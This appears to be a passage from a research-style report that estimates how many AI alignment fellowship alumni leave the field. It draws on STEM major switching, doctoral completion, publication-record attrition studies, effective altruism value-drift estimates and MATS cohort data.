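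Of the high performers who entered STEM, 36% left, 10% by dropping out of college and 26% by switching to another subject. Among low performers, 71% left, 57% by dropping out and 14% by switching. High performers left other subjects at similar or higher rates, between 31% and 44%.

Among students who did not drop out, about 28% of high performers and 32% of low performers switched. Chen concluded that high performers are more prone to switch, which is true of all students who started, but that group includes low performers who dropped out and so could not switch. High ability seems to have made students less likely to fail, but to have had much less effect on whether they decided to do something else.

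Chen's 2013 figures on colleges fit this fairly well. At very selective colleges, 12% of STEM entrants dropped out, compared with 38% at colleges that admit almost anyone. Among entrants who didn't drop out, 29% switched out of STEM at the very selective colleges and 43% at those that admit almost anyone. Both rates were lower at the very selective colleges, but the difference in dropping out was proportionally much larger.

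The definition of a high performer uses grades that students earned while they were deciding whether to stay, so someone who entered college with excellent marks, did badly in chemistry and left science may not qualify. The 36% therefore excludes some people whom an admissions officer would have considered just as promising, and the attrition rate for people selected *in advance* could well be higher.

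Chen also looked for characteristics that predicted switching among high performers, holding background and other coursework constant. Those who took less than a quarter of their first-year credits in STEM had a 61% predicted chance of switching, compared with 18% for those who took at least half. Taking more STEM courses might not have kept the first group in STEM, since students who already doubt that they want to do science take fewer science courses.

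Poor science grades also strongly predicted switching. High performers whose first-year STEM grades were at least a full point below their other grades had a 68% chance of switching, compared with 24% for those without a gap. But few strong students had a gap that large. Over the whole of college, only 0.4% of the high performers who switched had one. Most of them had science grades close to their other grades, so many must have left for other reasons. A later section covers the reasons students gave in interviews and surveys.

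### Learning how good one is at science

Transcripts show what students did, but not what they had expected to do. In *A Major in Science?*, the economists Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner surveyed 655 students before classes began, about 85% of those who entered Berea College in Kentucky in 2000 and 2001, and then surveyed them about twelve times a year. Students gave their percentage chance of graduating at all and of finishing in each of seven groups of subjects, rather than naming one intended major. The researchers later compared these answers with college records.

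More students expected to finish with a degree in science than in any other field. About 20% considered it their most likely outcome, and the average student gave it a 16% chance, but only 7% finished with a science degree. Very few students switched into science from other fields to replace those who left.

Several things could explain why so many left. Students may have found that they didn't want to work that hard. They may have treated science as a gamble from the start, intending to stay only if it went unusually well. Or they may have expected to do well and then found that they didn't.

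The survey results support the last explanation. Over the first year, the average grade that students expected in science fell by 0.18 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.01 to 0.08 in other subjects. Among those who had thought science their likeliest outcome, it fell by 0.30. The time they expected to spend studying if they majored in science rose by about ten minutes a day, which is hard to reconcile with unwillingness to work. *Math or Science?*, an earlier paper by Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner, reached the same conclusion about effort. Students who started out in science thought they were as likely to finish in their chosen subject as other students did in theirs, so they were not treating science as a gamble.

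To estimate how much these mistakes mattered, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner built a model of how each student's stated chances depended on expected grades and expected income. They first ran it with students' real expectations, and it predicted that 17.2% would finish in science. They then replaced the expected grades with the grades that similar students had earned, and the prediction fell to 12.1%. The true figure among the 572 students with complete data was 8.2%. Mistaken beliefs about grades therefore account for about 56% of the gap:

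(17.2 − 12.1) / (17.2 − 8.2) ≈ 0.56

Correcting beliefs about income as well lowered the prediction to 10.4%. Most of the remaining gap between the prediction and the actual outcome was due to dropping out, which the model explains badly. Students thought they had about a 14% chance of dropping out, but 36% did. Excluding dropouts, the fully corrected model predicts that 12.7% would finish in science, very close to the actual 12.8%.

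This is good evidence about Berea, but it may apply less well elsewhere. The college takes students from low-income families and charges no tuition, and the researchers warn that such students may know unusually little about what college will involve. Someone who has already finished a computer science degree has much better information about their ability. The 56% figure also depends on the model being roughly right about what students weigh up when they choose.

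In their first year, students took seven or eight courses outside science for every one or two in it. Even so, the surveys show that their science grades affected their expectations about science slightly more than all their other grades together, and the effect more than doubled for those who took at least three science courses. Students learned a good deal about their prospects in other subjects from courses outside those subjects. People mostly seem to have to try science to find out whether they are good at it, so some early leaving is a downside of letting them try.

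AI may be weakening this process. According to Times Higher Education's *AI use 'ignored' as Australia lauds surging success rates* (2026), student attrition in Australia has fallen to a record low, most likely because of "cognitive offloading" to chatbots. If so, fewer students now fail, but their grades are a poorer guide to what they can do without AI, and some may discover that a subject doesn't suit them only after they graduate. The US cohorts described above had all finished or nearly finished college before chatbots became common, so their exit rates may overestimate those of today's students.

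### Leaving a doctorate

Doctorates take so long that the share of students who have finished is a poor guide to how many have left. The Council of Graduate Schools collected data from 30 universities on students who started between 1992–93 and 1994–95. *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition* (Sowell, 2008) reports outcomes for about 12,100 of them. After ten years, 57% had finished, 31% had left and about 12% were still enrolled.

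In the table, the enrolled share is what remains after subtracting the other two shares. The last column is the annual exit rate among students still enrolled. Sowell's completion figures start in year three, so completion is assumed to be zero in the first two rows.

| End of year | Finished | Left | Still enrolled | Annual exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6% | 94% | 6% |
| 2 | 0% | 14% | 86% | 9% |
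| 3 | 5% | 20% | 75% | 7% |
| 4 | 11% | 23% | 66% | 4% |
| 5 | 23% | 25% | 52% | 3% |
| 6 | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4% |
| 7 | 46% | 28% | 26% | 3% |
| 8 | 51% | 29% | 20% | 4% |
| 9 | 55% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | 57% | 31% | 12% | 7% |

About two-thirds of the people who left did so in the first three years. The share of the cohort that had left rose by three percentage points in year four and then by one or two points a year. These increases are small partly because most of the cohort had graduated by then and could no longer leave. Among those still enrolled, the exit rate fell by about half after year three and then stayed near 3% or 4%. The apparent rise in that rate at the end may be real or may come from rounding, since each late increase is a single percentage point of the original cohort.

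Graduation also limits the total who leave, because graduates can no longer drop out. If nobody graduated and everyone faced the exit rates in the last column, about 40% would have left by year ten instead of 31%. An ordinary career has no equivalent of graduation, so the yearly rates are a better guide to career attrition than the 31%.

Subjects can rank differently by the share of students who finished than by the share who left. After ten years, 55% of students in mathematics and the physical sciences had finished, compared with 49% in the humanities, but more had also left, 37% compared with 32%. Both shares were lower in the humanities because 19% of students there were still enrolled, compared with 8% in mathematics and the physical sciences. In engineering 64% had finished, in the life sciences 63% and in the social sciences 56%, and about 27% had left in each.

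Completion rates varied more between individual disciplines. The rate was 78% in civil engineering, 59% in physics, 51% in mathematics and only 41% in computer science, the closest of these to most alignment work. Sowell did not give separate figures for computer scientists who had left and those still enrolled. One possible reason scientists and engineers leave more often than humanities students, mentioned in Inside Higher Ed, is that a few years of graduate training can already get them a well-paid job. This would apply to computer scientists more than to most, but the enrolment data can't confirm it.

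Early attrition then seemed to fall. In mathematics and the physical sciences, 30.7% of students who started in 1992 had left within four years, compared with 24.7% of those who started in 1998, according to the council's figures in Inside Higher Ed. The drop was smaller in engineering, from 23.2% to 21.4%, and the rate in the humanities hardly changed. Sowell hoped that graduate schools' efforts to keep students were responsible, but said that the data could not explain why subjects differed.

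### Minority students in STEM doctorates

The council's later project covered Black, Hispanic and Native American students in STEM doctoral programmes at 21 universities. In *Doctoral Initiative on Minority Attrition and Completion*, Sowell, Allum and Okahana (2015) reported on 3,829 students who started between 1992 and 2005. After seven years, 44% had finished, 36% had left and 20% were still enrolled. Among the 2,530 students they could follow for ten years, 54% finished.

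Mathematics and the physical sciences again lost the largest share of students. Within seven years, 47% had left and 39% had finished. In the social sciences, which this project counted as STEM, about the same share had finished (38%), but only 33% had left and 29% were still working on their degrees. Students who already had a master's degree were somewhat more likely to finish within seven years than those without a graduate degree (47% against 42%), and less likely to leave (32% against 39%).

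The project also compared students by starting date. Seven-year completion rose from 42% for those who started in 1992–96 to 47% for those who started in 2003–05, but attrition barely changed, at 35% in the first group and 36% in the last. Completion rose because fewer students were still enrolled after seven years. A university that reported only completion would therefore seem to have improved its retention.

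Half of those who left did so within 23 months. Sowell and colleagues took this as a sign that the risk is highest early on, but noted that nearly half of leavers went at a more advanced stage. The true median is probably somewhat later than 23 months, because the calculation covered only departures by June 2012 but included students who had started as recently as that spring. Recent starters who would leave in, say, their fifth year had not yet done so, so only the early leavers among them were counted.

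### Newer and non-US doctoral figures

The Council of Graduate Schools' ten-year curve covers people who started more than 30 years ago. Later figures are mostly higher, though none uses the same method.

In Canada, 72% of people who began a doctorate in 2011–12 graduated within ten years, according to Statistics Canada's *The doctoral degree experience in Canada* (2025). The share was 79% in STEM subjects and 66% in others. After seven years, 72% of the Canadians in STEM had graduated, compared with 57% of the earlier American students in engineering and 48% of those in mathematics and the physical sciences. Part of the difference may be that Canadian students usually complete a master's degree first, so some who would have left early never start a doctorate. The Canadian figures don't separate those who left from those still enrolled, so up to 21% of STEM students could have left within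 ten years.

Statistics Canada also published graduation rates for doctoral students who took time out. Of those who took one year off, 88% graduated within ten years, compared with 72% of all doctoral students. The rate was 60% for two years off, 28% for three and 14% for four or more. These figures suggest that counting someone as lost after a single year away would usually be wrong. They don't show that a long break causes people to give up, since those who have already given up are also likely to be absent for years.

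Young, Overton and colleagues (2026), in *Using program-level completion metrics to support inclusive postgraduate cultures*, estimate that about 65% of American physics doctoral students finish, with little change over time. They used yearly totals of enrolled students, new students and degrees from 173 universities, rather than following individuals. If a department has 100 doctoral students, awards 15 degrees and admits 20 people, it should have 105 students the next year. If it has only 98, seven have left. Young and colleagues assume that physics students take about six years, so 65% completion corresponds to an exit rate of about 7% a year. Fellowships could use the same arithmetic, without tracing anybody, wherever they know how many people work in an organisation or office.

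*The Graduation Part II* (Denning and Turner, 2024) found that the completion rate across US graduate programmes was ten percentage points higher for people who started in 2013 than for those who started in 2004. The figures include law and master's degrees, so the rise among doctoral students alone could be larger or smaller. Some universities now publish completion rates regularly, such as the University of California, whose *Doctoral retention and completion* pages give eight-year and ten-year rates for each starting cohort. The alignment fellowships that give one percentage for all their alumni could easily adopt this format.

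### From students to a small group of selected adults

The pattern of leaving probably carries over to alignment work better than the percentages do. Doctoral students were about twice as likely to leave in each of the first three years as in the years just after, and much of the leaving from science majors happened as students found out how well they did. Both findings fit the idea that people try something, learn whether it suits them and leave if it doesn't. Adults who join a fellowship have already been through some of this, so many of those who would have left a technical field are already gone. But a good computer science student may never have had to choose a research question, and could still learn something discouraging in the first year.

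Selecting strong applicants should reduce the number who leave because they fail more than the number who leave because they change their minds. Few strong undergraduates dropped out, but a quarter of those who entered STEM switched to another subject. Alignment fellows rarely fail the way a student fails chemistry, so students who switched are a better comparison for them than students who dropped out.

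The predicted attrition rate depends most on the choice of reference class. Ten-year doctoral completion ranged from 41% in computer science to 78% in civil engineering, and STEM completion among undergraduates ranged from 34% to 71% depending on mathematics test results. There is no obvious rule for deciding where a former software engineer on a three-month fellowship belongs in these ranges. Even the right rate would only roughly predict how many people leave a small cohort. If 30% of a group of 120 leave on average, chance alone would move the result by about eight percentage points either way, and a funder's withdrawal could affect dozens of people in the same month.

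Leaving a programme is also different from leaving a field. Doctoral attrition includes computer science students who quit to do research at a company and excludes those who graduate and go into banking, so it could be higher or lower than the rate at which people abandon research.

Student records are least informative about people who leave because they can't find a job or funding. A physics student who passes their courses can usually stay until graduation, because the university has already given them a place. An alignment fellow who does equally well still needs an employer or funder for their next position, and may have to leave even if they want to continue.

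## Publication records: leaving research in the first ten years

Early-career scientists, like alignment fellows, have to find funding for each new post. University records stop covering them after they graduate, so researchers follow them through publication databases such as Scopus and Web of Science, which list each paper's date, its authors and their employers.

### Building a career from a list of papers

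The first step is to gather each person's papers under one identifier. The earliest paper marks the person's entry into the field. The latest marks their exit only if enough time has passed since it was published, because someone who last published a year ago may have a paper under review.

In *Quantifying Attrition in Science*, Kwiek and Szymula (2024) used Scopus records up to 2022 and counted someone as gone only after at least four years without a publication of any kind, meaning that the person's last one dated from 2018 or earlier. They placed the exit in the year after that last publication. A chemist with papers in 2000, 2003 and 2007 would therefore have entered in 2000 and left in 2008. A chemist whose latest paper came out in 2020 would count as present up to 2019, with nothing assumed about later years.

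Errors in author identifiers can make careers look longer or shorter than they were. A database may combine the short careers of two people with the same name into a single long one, or split the record of someone who changed her surname. Papers also appear some time after the work is done, so a doctoral student who quits in June may still have a paper published the following spring.

### The 2000 and 2010 cohorts

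Kwiek and Szymula followed 142,776 scientists in the 38 OECD countries who first published in 2000 and compared them with 232,843 who first published in 2010. All had at least two journal or conference papers and worked in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine. The two-paper minimum excludes people who wrote up one student project and never published again, so the results understate losses among everyone who tries research.

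About 30% of the 2000 cohort had stopped publishing within five years, 48% within ten and 68% within nineteen. The table gives the share still publishing.

| Years since first paper | Women, 2000 cohort | Men, 2000 cohort | Women, 2010 cohort | Men, 2010 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 80% | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 68% | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 9 | 52% | 57% | 41% | 42% |
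| 10 | 49% | 54% | not available | not available |
| 19 | 29% | 34% | not available | not available |

These averages combine very different careers. Medicine supplied 39% of the 2000 cohort, and a doctor who publishes twice during training and then treats patients for 30 years counts as having left science. Retention also varies widely by country. Among women in medicine who first published in 2000, 42% in Germany and 72% in Portugal were still publishing ten years later. The United States, where many alignment fellowships take place, had the second-lowest retention of the 38 countries after nineteen years, at about 25% for women and 30% for men.

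The next table shows how many years passed before half of each cohort had stopped publishing.

| Field | 2000 cohort | 2010 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 12 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 18 | 9 |
| Physics and astronomy | 12 | 8 |
| Engineering | 9 | 6 |
| Biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology | 9 | 8 |
| Medicine | 13 | 9 |
| All 16 fields | 11 | 8 |

Computing and mathematics are the fields closest to technical alignment work, and the time halved in both. Computing also grew the most of the fields in the table, from 6,424 new authors in 2000 to 15,119 in 2010. Many of the additional authors may never have planned an academic career.

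The gender gap in retention nearly closed between the two cohorts. Nine years after their first paper, women in the 2000 cohort were five percentage points less likely than men to still be publishing, compared with one point in the 2010 cohort. The gap narrowed because retention fell more among men (14 points) than among women (10 points), so a programme that tracked only the gap would have mistaken this decline for an improvement.

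In computing, mathematics and physics, Kwiek and Szymula found no significant difference between men's and women's curves in either cohort. Women made up only 16% of new computing authors in 2000 and 18% in 2010. Kwiek and Szymula suggest that women who publish two papers in such a male-dominated field have already been heavily selected. This would be the same selection effect that makes retention among fellowship alumni hard to interpret. In biochemistry, where women were about half of new authors, half the women in the 2010 cohort had stopped publishing after seven years and half the men after nine.

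### How much of the decline is real

Some of the apparent decline between the cohorts probably comes from the rule for deciding who has left. A person who published in 2018 and not again until 2023 counts as having left because the data end in 2022, but someone who took an equally long break starting in 2005 does not, because their later papers are in the database.

Some of the people counted as leaving the 2000 cohort may only have been between papers when the data ended. The cohort's losses slowed after the early years but sped up again toward the end, from 4.6% of those remaining in year 14 to 7.2% in year 19. Retirement is an unlikely explanation, because most of these people were probably in their forties. The 2010 cohort reached the same calendar years between its fifth and ninth years, when many of its members were still publishing irregularly. Among members of the 2010 cohort who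 were still publishing, about 5% of the men and 6% of the women typically went four years or more between papers, compared with about 2% in the 2000 cohort.

The early part of the comparison is therefore more reliable. After three years, 81% of the 2000 cohort and 77% of the 2010 cohort were still publishing. After five years the figures were 70% and 64%, and anyone counted as gone by then had published nothing for at least eight years. These figures suggest that the fall in retention is real, though the 13-point difference after nine years is probably too large. The nine-year figure for mathematics is also less reliable than the six-year figure for computing, because it falls in the last year in which the method could record an exit.

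### Half gone in five years

*Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) found that the time it took half of new scientists in astronomy, ecology and robotics to leave fell from 35 years for those who entered in the 1960s to five years for those who entered in the 2010s.

The choice of disciplines explains little of the gap between five years and Kwiek and Szymula's eight. It might explain the gap for robotics, since half of the 2010 cohort in computing and engineering had stopped publishing after six years. But reaching that point took eight years in physics and astronomy and nine in environmental science, so astronomers and ecologists should have lasted longer than five.

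The definition of an entrant probably matters more. Milojević and colleagues took the year of a person's first paper in a discipline's principal journals as the year of entry, as Taylor explains in *Scientists Don't Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore*. They also measured career length from those journals alone, which Sidelmann and Grimstrup (2025) point out as a weakness in *Competition and survival in modern academia*. An ecologist who published in a leading ecology journal in 2008 and afterwards only in forestry journals would count as having left, though Kwiek and Szymula would have counted the forestry papers. Milojević and colleagues also counted people as having left after a three-year gap in publishing, instead of waiting at least four years.

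The time it takes for half of entrants to stop publishing can more than double depending on who counts as an entrant. Berkes, Marion and colleagues studied 154,021 people with biomedical doctorates. Among those whose work was moderately interdisciplinary, more than 20 years passed before half had stopped publishing. Kwiek and Szymula, who counted all authors in biochemistry and related fields, found figures of eight and nine years. Some of the difference is due to the period, since the doctorates went back to 1970. But a sample of people with doctorates also leaves out technicians, students who published and then dropped out, and others who may never have wanted a research career. The equivalent choice in alignment is between counting everyone who has written up a course project and counting only people who have finished a fellowship.

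The long-term decline is not entirely due to the choice of journals. Sidelmann and Grimstrup collected the full publication records of 30,149 authors in theoretical high-energy physics. Nearly all who started before the 1980s were still publishing more than a decade later, but by the 2010s this was true of half or fewer. They excluded people whose first and last papers appeared in the same year. They also counted some recent pauses as exits, so the latest figures are probably too low, but not by enough to explain a decline this large.

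### Authors who never lead a paper

Milojević and colleagues also found that the share of scientists who spent their whole careers as supporting authors, without ever leading a paper, rose from 25% to 60% after the 1960s. They describe these people as a growing temporary workforce. Many are postdoctoral researchers, technicians or research scientists who move between short contracts.

Part of this rise would have happened even if nobody's job had changed. A paper has one lead author whether the team has two people or ten, so larger teams leave more people without a lead authorship. Shorter careers have a similar effect, because someone who leaves after three years has had less time to lead anything. The 60% figure is good evidence that many researchers now leave without having run a project, but weaker evidence that supporting roles cause people to leave.

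Milojević and colleagues found that people who published more early on tended to stay in research longer, but that neither this nor early citations or collaboration reliably predicted individual careers. Sidelmann and Grimstrup found that early productivity and collaboration had become reliable predictors in theoretical physics as competition grew. The results may differ because of the field or because Sidelmann and Grimstrup had fuller records. In either case, the people who publish most early on may have been the most determined to stay, so a programme that helps a fellow publish one more paper would not necessarily keep them in research.

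### People who stop publishing but keep doing research

Both studies measure how long people publish, not how long they do research. Walsh, one of Milojević's co-authors, said in Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams* that the team could not tell where people went after they stopped publishing. He named teaching, research administration and industrial research as possibilities. A scientist writing for the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2018) objected to calling such people a "temporary workforce" because many have scientific careers outside university research.

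Publication records are likely to be least reliable as a measure of leaving research in computing. In Lab Manager's *'Dropout' Rate for Academic Scientists Has Risen Sharply in Past 50 Years*, Milojević said that the dropout rate was highest among roboticists, probably because of well-paid private-sector jobs, and lowest in astronomy, where there are fewer jobs outside universities. *Career Transitions and Trajectories* (2018) matched 6,781 people with computer science doctorates from leading US departments to their LinkedIn profiles. Most had gone straight into industry. Leaving academia was the usual next step for them, so it is weak evidence that they gave up research.

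Employment records can show where AI researchers went. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, describes how economists linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau data on their employers and pay. It reports that the share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, and that researchers who moved to industry published less but patented more. Those who file patents are clearly still doing technical work, even if their publication records taper off.

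In AI, success can lead researchers to publish less. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (2026) compared people who had papers accepted by a leading AI conference with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by two to six percentage points, and those who moved then published fewer papers. Some of the most promising researchers may therefore look like early leavers in publication records.

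None of these results gives the share of people who stopped publishing but continued to do research. *Voices of Her* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes closer, using Google Scholar profiles of AI researchers with at least 100 citations. Of 6,270 who had published nothing since 2018, 3,521 (56%) listed only a company as their employer. About 12% of all those working only in industry had stopped publishing, twice the share among everyone else. But a company affiliation doesn't prove that someone does research, and the 100-citation minimum excludes most people in the first few years of their careers.

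*A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience* surveyed people with neuroscience doctorates. Of the 437 respondents who were not in research-focused academic posts, 134 (31%) did research outside academia. The 437 include 52 people whom the researchers left out of their main analysis because they worked outside science. Some of the 134 probably still published, and neuroscientists have fewer industrial research jobs to choose from than computer scientists.

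These shares show how much the correction could matter. Let P be the share of a cohort still publishing, and s the share of the others who still do research. The share still in research is then

R = P + s(1 − P)

For the 2010 computing cohort after six years, P is about 0.5. If s were 0.31, as among the neuroscientists, about 65% would still be doing research. If s were 0.56, the share of AI researchers who had stopped publishing and worked only at companies, 78% would be. Neither value of s was measured on people like those in the cohort, so these estimates are rough. But most of the cohort could still be doing research even with a six-year half-life for publishing.

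*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), a study of delayed grants, points out that payroll data have a gap too, since they stop at the border. A researcher who moves from Berkeley to London disappears from US employment records, but their papers still appear in Scopus, so the two methods work best together.

### Alignment work outside the journals

Alignment researchers often publish blog posts, forum posts and reports on their employer's website, and databases of journal and conference papers usually leave these out. AI companies also keep some research internal. Publication records would therefore miss many people who are still in the field.

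Suppose Dana, the invented entrant from the first section, published two conference papers from her fellowship in 2024. Her next employer put its test results on its own website, and she wrote no more papers. Kwiek and Szymula's method would eventually count her as having left research in 2025, although she spent all of that year testing AI models for dangerous behaviour. If another fellow had moved to capabilities work and kept publishing, the same method would have counted him as retained, because it is much easier to classify papers in a database as computer science than to determine whether the work makes AI safer.

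These errors work in opposite directions, and their relative size is unknown. The six-year half-life in computing therefore doesn't contradict the fellowships' claims that about 80% of their alumni remain in the field. Most of those alumni also finished too recently for a fair comparison.

It is also too early to use the same four-year wait for most alignment entrants. With complete records to the end of 2026, it could only identify people whose last paper appeared in 2022 or earlier. MATS's first programme began in the winter of 2021–22, so almost none of its alumni would have had time to enter the field, publish and be counted as gone. A two-year wait would give results sooner, but it would wrongly count more people as having left. Among computing researchers in the 2010 cohort who were still publishing, about one in ten typically went at least two years between publications.

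A useful study of repeat authorship in AI safety would need to include preprints, forum posts and company reports as well as formal papers. Researchers could take everyone who first wrote about alignment in a given year, record whether they did so again in each later year, and have someone classify the topics without knowing who had attended which programme. They would also need to find out where those who had stopped publishing worked, and ask a sample of these people what they were working on. Without that last step, the study would be least accurate for people at AI companies, who may be doing alignment work they can't publish.

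## What the base rates predict for alignment entrants

No programme has followed a whole cohort of alignment entrants for five years, so for now a forecast of attrition has to use a base rate, meaning how often people left a comparable group. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of comparison group, or reference class, and no single group is comparable to everyone from course graduates to senior staff.

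### A comparison group for each stage

Someone who has just finished an introductory alignment course is most like an undergraduate in a first major. Both are trying a demanding subject before they know how good they are at it, and both can switch easily. Chen found that 48% of STEM entrants left within six years, or about 10% of those remaining each year.

If 10% of people left each year, about 80% would remain after two years. BlueDot Impact's follow-up of its 2022 course found only 37% of participants working roughly full-time on AI safety after about that long. Chen's students already had a place in their subject, whereas most course graduates still had to find work in the field. The student rate is therefore a rough guide to how many people lose interest, but it doesn't reliably predict how many get a job.

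Fellowship alumni have more in common with early-career scientists. They have done research under supervision, and they need funding for their next position. In the 2024 survey by MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, and 60% had a master's degree or doctorate. Doctoral students are a worse match because they can usually keep their place until they graduate. Among the scientists Kwiek and Szymula followed, 30% of those who started in 2000 and 36% of those who started in 2010 had stopped publishing within five years.

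This match has weaknesses too. The most common publication among MATS alumni was a forum post, so many would not have met Kwiek and Szymula's minimum of two journal or conference papers. They may have been at an earlier career stage, when more people leave. Governance fellows fit even less well, since many hope to work in government or at think tanks, where people don't need to publish papers to stay employed.

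People who have lasting jobs in alignment and friends and colleagues in the field most resemble highly engaged participants in effective altruism. *More empirical data on 'value drift'* (Todd, 2020) estimates that about 10% of the 500 or so most engaged and socially integrated participants would leave or become less involved over five years. Its estimates are 20% for the 2,000 most engaged, 30% for keen supporters without close social ties to the movement, and 40% for people who had pledged to donate but did little else.

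The 10% figure is probably too low for alignment staff. It rests largely on 24 speakers at a 2014 retreat, only one of whom had dropped out six years later. Todd's team classified people mainly from personal knowledge, and counted someone as a dropout only if they had stopped both engaging with the movement and doing work that its members commonly considered high-impact. Todd's colleague Robert Wiblin added that they would not normally count someone as a dropout for taking a different job to do good. A safety researcher who moved to capabilities work for that reason could therefore count as retained.

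### Three forecasts for 100 alumni

If a share S of a group remains after five years, and the exit rate is the same every year, that rate is

h = 1 − S^(1/5)

If two-thirds remain after five years, the constant annual attrition rate h is 7.8%, because the fifth root of 0.667 is 0.922. The table applies the same calculation to three possible five-year losses among 100 fellowship alumni.

| Gone after five years | Annual exit rate | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years |
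|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 98 | 96 | 90 |
| A third | 7.8% | 92 | 85 | 67 |
| Half | 12.9% | 87 | 76 | 50 |

A loss of a third is the best starting point, because it comes from the closest match and by far the largest sample. The evidence for a loss of half is weaker. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie reported that roughly half of the people he had known in effective altruism had drifted away over five years. But Todd calculated from Savoie's follow-up comments that most of the drifters in the more dedicated group had only reduced their involvement, and that about two of the 16 had dropped out completely. Better evidence for a loss of half comes from computing, where half of the scientists who started in 2010 had stopped publishing after six years.

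Todd's 10% describes people who had already become deeply involved, so it can apply to only some alumni. Suppose 30 of the 100 have secure posts and leave at 2.1% a year, while the other 70 leave at 12.9%. After five years, 27 of the first 30 and 35 of the other 70 remain. The total of 62 is close to the figure in the middle row.

### How long ago the alumni finished

Comparing these forecasts with the 78% and 80% that MATS has reported requires knowing how long ago the average graduate had finished. MATS has not published that, but cohort sizes and dates give a fair estimate.

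The first two cohort sizes below are from MATS's *Summer 2022* and *Winter 2023* pages, and the third is from Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023). The winter 2023–24 figure is from MATS's retrospective on that programme, and the summer 2024 figure is from MATS's alumni profile *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*. MATS scheduled the last cohort to finish on 23 August 2024. The other end dates are approximate. The table uses April 2024 as the date of the survey and September 2025 as the date of the 80% figure.

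| Cohort | Fellows | Finished | Months to April 2024 | Months to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | August 2022 | 20 | 37 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | February 2023 | 14 | 31 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | August 2023 | 8 | 25 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | March 2024 | not included | 18 |
| Summer 2024 | 90 | August 2024 | not included | 13 |

Alumni had finished the program an average of about 13 months before the 2024 survey and about 22 months before the 2025 announcement, weighting by cohort size. Including the small pilot of winter 2021–22 would add less than a month to either average. If MATS looked up its alumni some time before the announcement, the second average would be shorter.

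Applying each exit rate to each cohort's own age gives these predictions:

| Gone after five years | Predicted for the 2024 survey | Predicted for autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 96% |
| A third | 92% | 86% |
| Half | 86% | 78% |
| *Reported by MATS* | *78%* | *80%* |

The reported 80% is about what one would expect if between a third and a half of alumni left within five years, so it does not indicate unusually low attrition. Todd's most optimistic estimate would imply a much higher figure, 96%. The true share may also be lower than 80%. Żurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that retention across all such fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80%, and could well be lower for programmes that are short, remote or admit people less committed to the field.

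The 78% from 2024 is lower than all three predictions, even though those alumni had finished more recently. This is probably more because some had not yet found a position than because some had given up. Only 61% of the extension participants whom MATS followed up were working full-time on AI safety about five months later, and some of the others were still looking. Scientists in publication databases have already entered their field when tracking begins, so their curves don't include this waiting period.

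In 2026, while recruiting for its autumn cohort, MATS again reported 80% for alumni who had graduated before 2025. On average, they had finished about 30 months earlier. If this was a new count, it fits the middle forecast of 82% at that point, but MATS may equally have reused the old number.

### Why a constant rate misleads

Extending each of the two MATS figures at a constant rate gives very different forecasts. A share of 78% after 13 months implies that 21% leave each year, so 31% would remain after five years. A share of 80% after 22 months implies that 11% leave each year, so 55% would remain. Both figures include many of the same people, so the constant rate must be wrong for at least one of them.

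The most likely reason is that losses are concentrated in the early years. Doctoral students left at 6% to 9% a year in their first three years and at about half that rate afterwards. Todd guessed that losses in years five to ten would be 50% to 75% of those in the first five years, and warned against extrapolating from short-term rates.

Publication records are less clear. Exit rates calculated from the tables in Kwiek and Szymula rose in the 2000 cohort from 5% in the first year to 8% in the third, then fell to 5% by the tenth. In the 2010 cohort, they stayed between 9% and 10% from the second year to the eighth. Some of the difference between cohorts is probably due to the method, which miscounts recent pauses in publishing as exits. The low first-year rate is also partly due to the two-paper minimum and to papers that appear after their authors have left.

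Suppose that 100 alumni leave at rates of 16%, 10%, 6%, 4% and 2% in successive years. After two years 76 remain, as in the pessimistic row of the first table. After five years 67 remain, as in the middle row. Someone who saw only the two-year figure could not tell whether a third or half of the group would be gone by year five. They would need each cohort's retention at one, two and three years to see whether the losses were slowing.

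### Where alignment may differ from science

Strict selection should lower attrition a little, since strong undergraduates were much less likely than weak ones to drop out, though not much less likely to switch subjects. But the scientists in the reference class had also been selected, so the one-third figure already includes some of this effect. Selection for fellowships is also imprecise. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance, and the largest programmes receive thousands of applications per cohort, which leaves reviewers little time for each.

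The shortage of open posts is likely to raise attrition more. Suppose 4,000 people work in the field and 2,250 fellows finish in 2026. For 80% of those fellows to stay, 1,800 would need somewhere to work, which is 45% of the field's current size. Even if 8% of existing staff left that year, they would free only about 320 posts. The number of posts needed is below 1,800, because some people do two fellowships and others start a doctorate or already have a job. Still, the 80% figure comes from alumni who looked for work when far fewer people were finishing, so the 2026 cohorts are unlikely to find it as easy.

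Few of the advertised posts are for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected all 69 openings that eight AI safety organisations listed on their own recruitment systems on 17 June 2026. About four of the 69 (6%) were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had a senior title, such as director or chief of staff. Only 11 stated a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years. Anthropic's listings, most of which are not for safety work, had a similar share of early-career posts.

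These numbers may overstate the difficulty for fellowship alumni. Most titles not marked as senior did not indicate a level, so some of those jobs may have suited a strong junior candidate, and alumni can also get jobs through a mentor without applying to an advertisement. However, the count classed posts with "intern" or "fellow" in the title as early-career, so some of the four may have been temporary placements.

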